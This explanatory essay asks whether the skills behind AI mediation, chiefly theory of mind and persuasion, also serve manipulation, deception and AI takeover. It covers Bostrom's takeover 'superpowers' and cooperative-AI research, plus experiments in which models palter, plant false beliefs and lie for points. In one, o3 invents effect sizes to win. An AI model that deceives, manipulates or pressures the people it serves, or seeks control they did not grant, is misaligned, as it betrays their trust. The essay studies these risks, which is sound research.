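# Shared cognitive skills behind AI mediation, manipulation and takeover

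## The claim that the same skills serve mediation, manipulation and takeover

AI mediation means using an AI system to help people or organisations reach an agreement. Any mediator has to find out what the parties believe and want, predict how they will respond to a proposal, and word it so that they can accept it. A system that does this well might also be able to deceive or pressure them. Some AI safety researchers fear that, at a high enough level, the same abilities would let a system take power without people's consent. Researchers disagree about how much the helpful and harmful uses have in common, and the answer affects whether anyone can build a good AI mediator without also building a good manipulator.

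Suppose Ruth and Omar own a bakery together. Ruth wants to leave, and Omar wants to buy her half. They no longer trust each other, so each talks to a mediator privately. Ruth would accept $200,000 but fears delay because she has to pay for a house next month. Omar could raise $260,000 but fears that Ruth will open a rival shop down the street. Only the mediator knows that any price between $200,000 and $260,000 leaves both better off than no sale. It can suggest $230,000, payment within three weeks and a promise from Ruth not to compete nearby.

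The same facts would let the mediator cheat either of them. It could tell Ruth that Omar will not go above $205,000 and that his bank would need another two months to approve any higher offer. With the house payment coming, she would probably accept, and get $25,000 less than under the even split. Or it could get Omar to pay $255,000 by telling him that Ruth has been looking at empty shops. Facts that one party to a negotiation knows and the others do not, such as a lowest acceptable price, are called *private information*. A mediator is useful largely because people share this information with it.

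The words for these kinds of influence are easy to run together, but the bakery helps to keep them apart.

- A *mediator* is a third party that helps others reach an agreement they are free to refuse. Ruth and Omar can both walk out.
- *Persuasion* is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. It includes honest argument, such as explaining to Omar why Ruth's promise not to compete is worth paying for.
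- *Manipulation* is influence that works by getting round a person's reasoning instead of informing it. If the mediator brings up the house payment every time Ruth starts to think about the price, it manipulates her, even though the payment is real.
- *Deception* is deliberately causing a false belief. The invented $205,000 ceiling is a plain lie, but a deceiver can manage without lies. Suppose Omar once grumbled about his bank, and the mediator passes this on so that Ruth will think he is short of money. That is *paltering*, misleading someone with statements that are each true.
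- *Coercion* is getting something from others by threats or force. The mediator could demand a fee from Ruth for keeping her deadline secret.
- *Takeover* means that an AI system, or a small group using one, gains control that the rest of society did not grant and cannot take back. Nothing that happens to a bakery comes near this.

### The argument in premises

The pessimistic argument gets from the bakery to takeover in six steps.

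1. Brokering agreements takes three skills: *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to predict their behaviour from it; *planning theory of mind*, using a model of someone's beliefs and wants to choose actions that will change them; and finding words that move people.
2. Deceiving, manipulating and coercing people take the same three skills.
3. So an AI system that can broker agreements can also deceive, manipulate and coerce.
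4. A system far better than people at deceiving, manipulating and coercing could gain control over people who do not want to give it up.
5. The disputes that matter most, between states for example, need a mediator far better than people.
6. So AI good enough to help people coordinate is good enough to overpower them.

The first two premises are hard to deny. The inference to "can also deceive" is less secure, because it depends on what "the same skills" means. The conclusion also requires a claim about how much skill each task takes. A mediator is good enough if it does better than the available human mediators, or does as well for less money, but an AI attempting takeover has to beat everyone who resists it. The people a mediator deals with have chosen to answer its questions, whereas the targets of a takeover have every reason to hide what they know and to organise. The two tasks could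 therefore require very different levels of skill, and reasoning about definitions can't determine how different.

### Where the argument comes from

The link between social skill and takeover is the older part of the claim. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 8*, gives them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI would use strategizing to reach distant goals and overcome opposition, and social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards what it wants them to do. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, a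 level no mediator needs. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) paraphrases Bostrom's list and combines modelling people and manipulating them into one item, which assumes the link that the argument has to prove.

*Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) describes psychological modelling and social manipulation as skills that an advanced system would probably develop whatever its goal, because they help with almost any goal. It adds that manipulating a handful of people could be catastrophic if those people hold power, which is a lower threshold than in earlier work. However, the reading-group guide quotes a review of the book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which disputes Bostrom's argument as a whole, calls the talk of "intelligence" too vague and recommends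 looking at narrow tasks, where performance is better specified. That seems right for mediation too, because it is easier to measure whether a system can guess Ruth's lowest price than whether it is "good at coordination".

The link between cooperation and its harmful twins comes from a research programme that set out to make AI more helpful. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a field of research on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They organised it around four capabilities:

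- *Understanding* means taking adequate account of what one's actions will lead to, of how others will behave, and of the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour. Conscious reasoning is not required: a strategy that evolution or training has fitted to other players also counts.
- *Communication* covers building a shared vocabulary and, where interests conflict, getting past mistrust and deception.
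- *Commitment* is binding oneself in advance so that others believe a promise or a threat. Omar will pay more for Ruth's promise not to compete if she cannot easily break it.
- *Institutions* are the rules and norms around the parties, such as the court that would enforce that promise.

Dafoe and colleagues point out that more understanding can sometimes hurt cooperation. Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 1; if both defect, each earns 0; if only one defects, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. If the players know they will play exactly ten rounds, both will defect in the tenth, because no later round is left in which to punish defection. A player who foresees this has no reason to cooperate in the ninth round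 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. But it reaches the first round only if the players have at least ten levels of mutual knowledge about the game's length, where each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. With fewer levels, they may keep cooperating and both earn more. Skill at reading minds can therefore undermine cooperation even when nobody is deceived.

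*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes in a chapter on downsides that understanding, honest-seeming messages and commitment serve coercion as well as cooperation. According to GovAI's page on the paper, it led to the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the foundation's online course, makes the stronger claim that "essentially all the capabilities that provide influence over others" are *dual-use*, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Its examples include commitment, which makes both peace agreements and extortion possible; theory of mind, which helps people get along but also helps manipulators; and the ability to punish, which can be dangerous but also upholds the social norms on which cooperation depends.

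### Four things "the same skill" can mean

These papers all describe capabilities that serve two purposes. "Serving two purposes" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

1. The two tasks break down into the same steps. A fair offer and a swindle both begin with an estimate of Ruth's lowest price. Anyone can establish this with pencil and paper, but it says little about a particular machine, since two separate programs could each carry out the step.
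2. One internal mechanism does both jobs. In a language model, the same parts of the network would keep track of what Ruth believes whether the output is an honest proposal or a lie. Researchers can test for this by disabling those parts and checking whether both abilities fail.
3. Training one improves the other. Here the test is to train a model on honest mediation only and then measure whether it has become a better liar. It might have, even without a special mechanism for both, simply because it now follows long conversations better. The effect could also run in one direction only.
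4. The skill is shared, and only the disposition to misuse it differs. An honest mediator and a crooked one may know the same things about Ruth and be equally able to fool her. One of them doesn't.

The remedies differ accordingly. If the overlap stops at shared steps, engineers could in principle build a mediator that never acquires whatever else manipulation requires. If one mechanism serves both purposes, removing the harmful use will also damage the mediator. If training in mediation carries over to manipulation, well-meant research on mediation will make every model that benefits from it a somewhat better manipulator. If disposition is the only difference, developers cannot use skill tests to distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one, so they have to examine how a system behaves when it could gain from cheating.

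*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a taxonomy of abilities to test in AI systems, lists theory of mind separately from cooperation, deception and persuasion, which it treats as three distinct social skills. Listing these abilities separately does not show that a system can have one without the others. The taxonomy is consistent with the idea that one ability to read people contributes to several others, but it is also consistent with most other explanations of how they are related.

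### Capability, propensity and the order of development

Talk of disposition depends on distinguishing *capability*, what a system can do when it tries, from *propensity*, how often it does it unprompted or under given instructions. Suppose a mediator lies unprompted in 1 of 100 disputes, but lies convincingly in 90 of 100 when its operator asks it to. Its capability for deception is high and its unprompted propensity is low. If the operator is dishonest, only the second rate matters. A *truth constraint*, an instruction or training rule that limits a system to accurate claims, acts on propensity but may leave capability unchanged. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals, asks applicants to observe this distinction and favours measures that can distinguish desirable from undesirable uses.

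In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe also distinguishes cooperative disposition from cooperative skill. Dafoe grants that today's chatbots are nice, but says the research programme is about skill. The niceness also may not last, because people who send an AI system to bargain for them want it to represent them faithfully rather than be generous to the other side. The market for negotiating agents will therefore reward loyalty to one side, which makes it hard to rely on good dispositions alone.

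If the same capabilities can help or harm, the order in which capabilities arrive matters. *Differential development* means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of cars, where the number of road deaths depends partly on whether seat belts come before or after fast cars. It also admits the idea's weakness, that it might have been hard to see that seat belts would matter before the first crashes.

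Experts disagree about whether social skill makes AI safer or more dangerous. Dafoe compares two paths to very capable AI. On one, systems become superhuman at subjects like materials science while remaining amateurs at dealing with others. On the other, they become good at cooperation first. Some in the safety community prefer socially simple systems because these are less likely to outwit the people in charge, a view Dafoe attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Dafoe bets on cooperation first, arguing that rapid technical change will strain societies that still cannot solve their cooperation problems. According to Dafoe, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman agree that cooperative skill is very important but expect it to come from general progress, without special investment.

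Forethought, a research group, supports AI that improves coordination but is also wary of it. Its publications, as listed in Manifund's *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI*, include a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power and another calling for much more investment in AI that improves coordination. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) calls the general acceleration of *coordination technology*, tools that help people find, make or keep agreements, "somewhat fraught". Forethought wants projects to choose carefully which parts of the field to work on, and says it is not yet confident which parts are best.

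### Three positions

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) comes closest to a published case that the skills are inseparable. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write, meaning that a small error in building a system that understands people could produce one that uses the understanding against them. They also argue that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI understands people. When engineers inspect an AI's design for a city transit network, a plan that looks good probably is good if the AI knows nothing about people. But if the AI has an accurate model of what people approve of, the plan may look good because the AI has fitted it to the inspectors. The same problem applies to mediation. Ruth, having sold for $205,000 and made her house payment, might well give the mediator five stars even if it had manipulated her.

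Kumar and Garrabrant propose more work on AI that does not model people. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a design of this kind, the "behaviorist genie". Its makers would prevent it from modelling minds beyond an approved level of detail, but it could still be useful for technology. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge problems with this approach. It is unclear how to tell such a system what people want, and even an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever set it. They also expect a system that learns from human text, as today's language models do, to develop models of people more readily than one that learns in a computer-generated world. They do not call their arguments decisive. Closeness in design space concerns how easily a mistake could happen, and leaves open whether careful builders could keep the two apart.

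Others think that some of the beneficial skills can be developed separately from the harmful ones and some cannot. Clifton and Martin (2022), in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, accept that understanding others makes it easier to deceive them and that commitment can serve coercion. They conclude that researchers should work on skills that robustly improve social welfare and avoid those that are dangerously dual-use, which assumes that some skills of the first kind exist. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether they do and name a few candidates. This position is appealing because it allows researchers to make progress piece by piece. For example, a device that takes Ruth's and Omar's limits confidentially and reports only whether they overlap needs no theory of mind. But it cannot find out about the rival shop, and much of a mediator's value comes from such discoveries. The Cooperative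 AI Foundation still wants researchers to investigate how far beneficial skills can be developed separately.

On the remaining view, the skills do overlap, but the concern should be who holds them and under what restraint. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe calls cooperative skill a dual-use capability, beneficial or harmful depending on who has it. The 2020 paper hypothesizes that large and broadly distributed gains in cooperative competence tend to make people better off overall, and it gives two theoretical reasons. The first is that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, so harm to outsiders comes only as a secondary effect. The second is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, much as two chess players who both train hard end up roughly where they stood relative to each other. The paper also gives a historical reason, which is that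 larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

The chess argument holds only if the skill is "broadly distributed". A dishonest mediator will find Ruth and Omar harder to fool if each has a capable AI adviser, but if only the mediator has one, nothing offsets that advantage. Dafoe raises a similar worry about whole societies, that AI systems that cooperate much better with each other than with humans might leave humans out of their agreements. Takeover is the extreme case, where the chess argument fails because one system or one small group has the skill and everyone else lacks it.

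## How language models track and change what others believe

Researchers have tested theory of mind more than any other skill in the pessimistic argument. Many of the tests are based on an experiment with children that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who says "the basket" has separated Sally's belief from the facts, which children usually learn to do between the ages of four and six. Psychologists call this a *false-belief test*. The belief has to be false, because otherwise a child could answer correctly just by knowing where the marble is.

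Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, recall Wimmer and Perner's remark that deception depends on the ability to recognize when someone else's belief is false. To deceive people on purpose, one has to make their false belief part of one's plan. An honest mediator needs the same ability. If Omar wrongly believes that Ruth is planning a rival shop, the mediator has to notice his mistake before it can reassure him.

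Language models began to pass such tests a few years ago. GPT-4 solved about as many of forty newly written false-belief tasks as a six-year-old would. The psychologist Tomer Ullman doubted that such results had much to do with beliefs. In one standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann also report a reply to Ullman, in which many of the errors went away when researchers spelled out that a person can see through a transparent bag. On this account, the errors came more from misunderstanding transparent bags than from failing to track beliefs.

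Language models now almost always answer the plain question about Sally correctly. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, asked six models, and 99.7% of their answers were correct. Models may do this without using any mechanism specific to minds, since Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, traced part of the process to general mechanisms for detecting that a representation no longer matches the world.

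### Why predicting a belief is different from changing one

The rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them is enough to predict where Sally will look. Changing what she does requires planning theory of mind, which means knowing what she believes and wants, what she would conclude from new evidence, and what she would then do. It also means noticing when any of this is unknown and finding it out.

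Ackerman's experiment tests whether a model can track a teammate's beliefs and act on them. The model plays a text game in which characters walk in and out of a room while others move objects between containers. At the end, a teammate has to name what is in one container, such as the bag, and a correct answer earns a point. The model can tell the teammate what is there, which loses half a point, or pass with no penalty, so it should speak up only if the teammate's belief is out of date. Models that had to act without writing out any reasoning chose correctly only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of who believed what, they reached 97%. They could act correctly on beliefs they were given, but had difficulty keeping track of beliefs while choosing an action. When allowed to reason first, the best models were nearly perfect.

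### One round of MindGames

In Ackerman's game the model only has to decide whether to speak. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder game, MindGames, in which a persuader has to choose what to say to someone whose mental state it may not know.

There are three proposals, for example policies on AI. Each one raises, lowers or leaves unchanged the safety of AI models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them, which makes nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine and wants proposal A to win. The target doesn't know four of them and initially prefers proposal C.

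Suppose the target likes all three things. It gives a proposal one point for each thing it raises and takes one away for each thing it lowers. On the facts it starts with, A and B score 0 and C scores 1. The four missing facts are that A speeds up development, that C makes models less safe, that B speeds up development, and that B raises trust. If the persuader reveals them in that order, the scores change like this:

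| The target has just learned | A | B | C | It chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (in a tie it keeps its earlier choice) |
| C makes models less safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

So the persuader has to disclose exactly two of the missing facts and then stop. Praising A is not enough to win, and telling the target everything loses the game. The rules forbid false statements about the proposals, but a persuader who wins has still left the target believing that A suits it best when B does. By the definition given earlier, that is paltering. (In this example the target does at least end up better off than with C.)

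In the 2025 experiments, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal with the highest score on the facts it had. It believed whatever the persuader told it and answered truthfully if asked what it knew or liked, but it never volunteered information. In half the games the persuader could see the target's preferences and knowledge on the screen, and in the other half it had to ask about them.

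Random disclosure rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are needed to win, two spoil the result and five make no difference. A persuader who discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]. The first factor is the chance of avoiding both spoiling facts, and the bracket is the chance of then including both needed ones. The probability of winning is highest with six facts, at 7.5%. Moore and colleagues rounded this up to 10% and asked whether persuaders did better.

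The 124 human participants won 29% of the games in which they had to ask the target what it knew and liked, and 22% of those in which they could see this information, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people never won, and a few won every time. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, won 78% of games when it could see the information, but did no better than chance when it had to ask. One reason seems to be that it seldom asked about everything the target knew and liked. People did so in about 40% of games, and none of the language models did so in more than 23%.

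### When the targets are people

A year later, the same group ran three experiments with o3, a stronger OpenAI model from April 2025, and reported them in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). In the first, they repeated the test with the bot and compared o3 with the human games from 2025. In the second, they replaced the bot with people, who played a role with assigned preferences and earned a bonus for choosing well by them. In the third, the human targets reported their real preferences in a survey and then decided for themselves.

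| Target | AI, target's mind visible | Humans, target's mind visible | AI, has to find out | Humans, have to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot (o1-preview, 2025) | 78% | 22% | about chance | 29% |
| Bot (o3) | 65% | 22% | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned preferences (o3) | 66% | 35% | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own preferences (o3) | 94% | 54% | 43% | 37% |

Against the bot, o3 had the same weakness as o1-preview. Against people, it won about half of the games in which it had to find out for itself what was in the target's mind, somewhat more than the human persuaders did. Its lead over the human persuaders was statistically significant only when the target's mind was visible.

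When o3 couldn't see what people playing a role knew or preferred, it asked them about it only 0.4 times per game on average, compared with 4.7 times against the bot, so its improvement did not come from asking more. Instead, it told them 4.4 facts per game, compared with 1.9 for human persuaders. Moore and colleagues then worked out how the bot would have responded to the same conversations. It would have gone along with o3 in only 2% of those games, and with the human persuaders in 2% as well, so people also stop planning around what a target knows and wants when they can persuade without doing so.

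People were much easier to persuade than the bot, partly for innocent reasons. They volunteered what they wanted to know, so the persuader didn't have to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, they were willing to take the one the persuader preferred, while the bot stuck with its first choice. Judged by their assigned preferences, people in the role-play experiment never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. But o3 also used methods that the bot ignored. In one conversation it tried to change what the target cared about, arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. In another, against the bot, it made up sizes for the proposals' effects, a "10-point swing" in safety against 3 points for the others, although effects in the game have no sizes.

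Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind. They argue that when a persuader has to ask what the bot knows and wants, it can reliably persuade the bot only by finding this out and using it. o3 failed to do this. It then persuaded people while asking even less, with messages that would not have worked on a target that could be persuaded only in this way. They infer that o3 must have persuaded people in some other way, such as through rhetoric or sheer volume.

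The argument's weak point is inferring that o3 lacks planning theory of mind because it failed against the bot. The paper lists other possible explanations, including poor multi-step planning, limited working memory and a mismatch with an unnaturally unhelpful conversation partner. It also suggests splitting the skill into getting someone to reveal their mental states and working out which facts will then change their choice. o3 was bad at the first and much better than people at the second, so it seems fairer to say that o3 has half of planning theory of mind than that it has none.

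This complicates the shared-skill claim. If o3 could persuade people without finding out what they thought, then influence requires less understanding of people than mediation does. A system could fail to discover that Omar fears a rival shop and still talk Ruth into a bad price. In that case, Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal to build AI that does not model people would remove a mediator's most useful skill but might leave much of a persuader's skill intact.

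Understanding people can still help with persuasion. Against the bot, o3's success rate rose from 6% to 65% when it was shown the target's mental state. This seems to have helped against people with their own preferences too, raising the rate from 43% to 94%, though that difference is not statistically significant under a looser rule for which games to count. A mediator usually has this kind of information because the parties confide in it, and o3 outdid human persuaders in all three experiments when it had that information.

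These numbers are limited evidence because both models are old and all the data come from one game with five cover stories. The experiments with people also excluded more than half their games, mostly because the target's initial choice was not the one that best fitted their recorded preferences. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games. Much larger trials have directly tested whether AI persuades people in less artificial settings.

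### Planting true and false beliefs

Models can use rhetoric in MindGames. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* by removing conversation. The models they tested had to give simulated characters certain beliefs by controlling what the characters saw. A model could send characters in and out of rooms, move objects between rooms and containers, and change an object's state, such as a laptop's charge. The characters did as they were told and believed only what they had observed.

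Suppose Olivia is to believe that the laptop is in reception, and it really is. The model puts Olivia and the laptop in reception together, and the job is done. Now suppose she is to believe that it is in the break room when it is really in reception. The solution has three steps:

1. Put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send her to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception.

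The model has to wait until Olivia has left before moving the laptop, or she will see it move, and she must stay out of reception afterwards. Giving someone a true belief only requires that they see the evidence, but to give them a false one, the planner must also keep them from seeing some of it.

The study had 600 tasks, with 120 goals in each of five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Some goals combined two or three beliefs, and some concerned beliefs about beliefs, such as what Liam thinks Ava thinks. In 440 tasks, at least one belief had to be false, and GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of these. Forty human participants, who used a click-and-drag version and first had to pass two simple practice tasks, succeeded in 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in around 35%, and two older and smaller Claude models in almost none.

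Every model did better when the beliefs were true. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. Slater and colleagues call this "a positive signal for alignment efforts", since it suggests that models are better at informing people than at deceiving them. But the human participants also found false beliefs harder, which suggests that the models did worse because false beliefs take more work, rather than because developers had trained them to be reluctant to deceive.

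If so, the gap should shrink as models get better at planning. Suppose that instilling a true belief takes three steps and instilling a false one takes four. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed with 51% of the true beliefs and 41% of the false ones. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed with 97% and 96%. The real tasks are less regular than this, but the study's results fit the pattern, since the gap was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other capable models. I don't expect the gap to protect anyone from a model much better than GPT-5.

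One difference that could last is in the surroundings. Real people wander back into rooms, compare notes and wonder why someone has sent them to the cafeteria, which Slater's characters never do. Each independent way of finding out the truth is one more thing that a deceiver has to control, so lying to a large organisation may stay hard even for a very good planner. The bakery offers less protection because Ruth and Omar learn about each other's position mostly through the mediator, and a deceptive mediator would have few other sources to control.

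The study also compared planting a belief with answering questions about it. For each task, the models read a story in which someone had already achieved the goal, then answered questions about who believed what. In 172 of the false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions correctly but failed to plant the belief, and in 26 it did the reverse, as one would expect if prediction is easier. For GPT-5 the numbers were 62 and 74, so at least in this simple world, it was about as good at producing beliefs as at predicting them.

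### What newer models can do, and what a mediator needs

Later tests use models closer to current ones, and some of their tasks resemble a mediator's work. Their estimates of ability differ, mainly because they test different parts of the job.

One skill involved is turning knowledge of several people's situations into a plan. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models a scheduling problem with five people, sixteen time slots and five meetings. Some commitments can be moved with a penalty, and others cannot be moved. Partway through, two people learn that one of their commitments has become fixed, and in some versions only an intermediary hears about it. The model has to work out what each person believes about the calendars, then find the lowest-penalty plan that works given those beliefs. In matched cases, Claude Opus 5.5 got every person's beliefs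 right but found the best plan only 67.9% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro always found it, and GPT-6.1 Sol found it about four times in five. Giving Claude the correct beliefs helped only somewhat, so much of its difficulty was with the optimisation. This is a mild failure for a mediator, because ordinary software can do such calculations, including the solver that Yin and colleagues used to check the answers.

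Remembering who knows what is harder to delegate. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each model had a profession. One word suited the first player's profession, one suited the second's, one loosely suited both, and one was a common word unrelated to either. If both players know both professions, they should pick the word that loosely suits both. If only the first player knows the other's profession, both should pick the second player's word, since the second player knows only its own profession. If neither knows the other's profession, both should pick the unrelated word.

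Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to 100% in the first two versions but had trouble with the third unless it was prompted to consider what information its partner had. Most of the other thirteen models, which were smaller, succeeded in only 20–30% of games when one player had more information than the other. Rocca and colleagues found that models often treated their private information as if their partner had it too. This mistake could be harmful in mediation. A mediator that fails to account for Omar not knowing about Ruth's house payment may word a proposal in a way that reveals her deadline.

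Models also make the opposite mistake of failing to pass on what someone needs. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) put teams of agents in a simulated house where each could see only some of the rooms and send only a few messages. On the harder half of the tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, though on average they correctly answered 45% of questions about each other's knowledge. Most of the failures the researchers examined happened because agents did things such as withhold information, message the wrong recipient or overlook a partner's limits.

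The zero is less bad than it sounds, because a program wrote those tasks using mostly examples that leading models had already failed. On the easier half, one Gemini Pro model completed the task in 39% of its attempts but answered only 28% of the questions correctly, so models do not always know more about others than they can use.

A mediator must also notice what it doesn't know, so that it asks. o3 was weak at this in MindGames, and Ackerman found something similar. In one version of the game, the model itself has to name what is in a container, whose contents others may have changed while it was out of the room. It should then ask its teammate. Without reasoning first, no model did notably better than guessing, including recent ones that matched humans at judging what *others* knew. With reasoning, some reached the human level. Models seem to be better at modelling an adversary. Sohail,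 Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* that GPT-5 adapts its depth of reasoning to its opponent in a simple game.

Ackerman's game also has opponents, and its rules allow lying. A model uses the same judgement, that a player's belief is false, to decide to correct a teammate or leave an opponent alone. If an opponent's belief is true, lying to them may earn half a point. Models that reasoned first were much better at lying when it would earn points and staying silent when it wouldn't. The newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones, which Ackerman thinks may be due to training in good character. This is a change in propensity, and their capability to lie may be unchanged.

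Reasoning improved restraint the most. Models that answered without reasoning first tended to reveal what they knew, even to opponents. An honest mediator needs the same restraint. Omar shared his $260,000 limit in confidence, so the mediator has to keep it from Ruth in every message, even when she asks directly. The crooked mediator also keeps the limit secret, but lies about it.

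## Evidence from children, negotiators and primates

Psychologists have taught children to read minds and then checked whether they lied more. None of the experiments described so far did this with a language model. Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, worked with three-year-olds who seemed unable to lie. *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, a summary by the paper's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, describes the game they used. A child hid a candy under one of two cups while an adult's eyes were closed. The adult then asked where it was and chose whichever cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the candy only by pointing to the empty cup. Ten candies would earn a favourite sticker. The researchers selected 42 children who pointed to the cup with the candy all ten times.

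Some of these children, chosen at random, then had six sessions about what other people know and believe. In one exercise, a child learned that a pencil box contained something other than pencils, and had to work out what someone who hadn't looked inside would expect. The other children, the control group, practised reasoning about quantities. Afterwards, the children who had learned about minds lied more in the candy game than the control group, and the difference lasted more than a month. The control group also lied more over time, so the lessons probably sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

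Learning to deceive can also improve the skills it relies on. *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits*, from Neuroscience News, describes an experiment with 42 children of about the same age who could not yet deceive. Researchers taught some of them how to win a similar game. After four days of play, those children had improved at theory of mind and self-control, while the control group had not.

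Getting better at understanding what other people think can also lead children to tell more polite lies. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag, and had the giver ask how they liked it. The 66 children in the study had all answered truthfully the first time. About half then attended four weekly classes on stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffs and jokes, while the others read stories about physical events. Two weeks after the classes ended, the first group scored 0.81 on a two-point scale of polite lying and the second group scored 0.21, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Six months later, the first group had lost its lead in both theory of mind and polite lying.

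The two faded together, which is some evidence that one depended on the other. But the classes taught planning theory of mind as well as how to read minds. In one story, a girl gets a friend off a swing by pretending that his mother wants him home, and the teacher asked the children what a character could say to change another character's mind. The study therefore can't show that understanding people would have been enough.

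### Helping, lying and bullying

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, let us directly compare the helpful and deceitful uses of theory of mind. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) covers helping, cooperating and comforting, and *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) covers lying.

| | Helping, cooperating, comforting | Lying |
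|---|---|---|
| Studies | 76 | 81 |
| Children | 6,432 | 7,826 |
| Ages | 2 to 12 | 2 to 14 |
| Correlation with theory of mind | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Of 100 children who are above average at theory of mind, how many are above average in this behaviour | about 56 | about 57 |

(The last row assumes that scores follow a bell curve. With no correlation, it would be 50.)

The correlations are small and almost equal, so a teacher who knows that a child is good at reading minds can infer very little about whether the child will be unusually helpful or unusually dishonest. Lee and Imuta also found that the link with theory of mind was strongest for keeping a lie going under questioning and weakest for telling one unprompted. Understanding people therefore seems to have more to do with how well children lie than with whether they choose to, which resembles the distinction between capability and propensity.

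Bullying is a better test of motive, because a bully and a child who stands up for the victim can both use insight into other children. Imuta, Song and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates* (2022), combined 128 studies of 187,454 children and adolescents. Bullies were no better or worse than others at theory of mind, but they had somewhat less empathy, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.22. Defenders of victims scored higher on both, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.32. The review concludes that bullies can take other people's perspectives but may not care enough about what they learn. The correlations for empathy and theory of mind are not strictly comparable, because researchers mostly measure empathy with questionnaires and theory of mind with tasks.

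In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were almost four. Self-control, understanding that people want different things, and understanding who has had access to a piece of information all predicted how the children's lying developed, but understanding false beliefs did not. A simple lie may require little more than knowing that the other person hasn't seen something and resisting the urge to tell them about it. If so, false-belief tests may miss the parts of theory of mind that matter most for simple lies.

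### The same people in cooperation and competition

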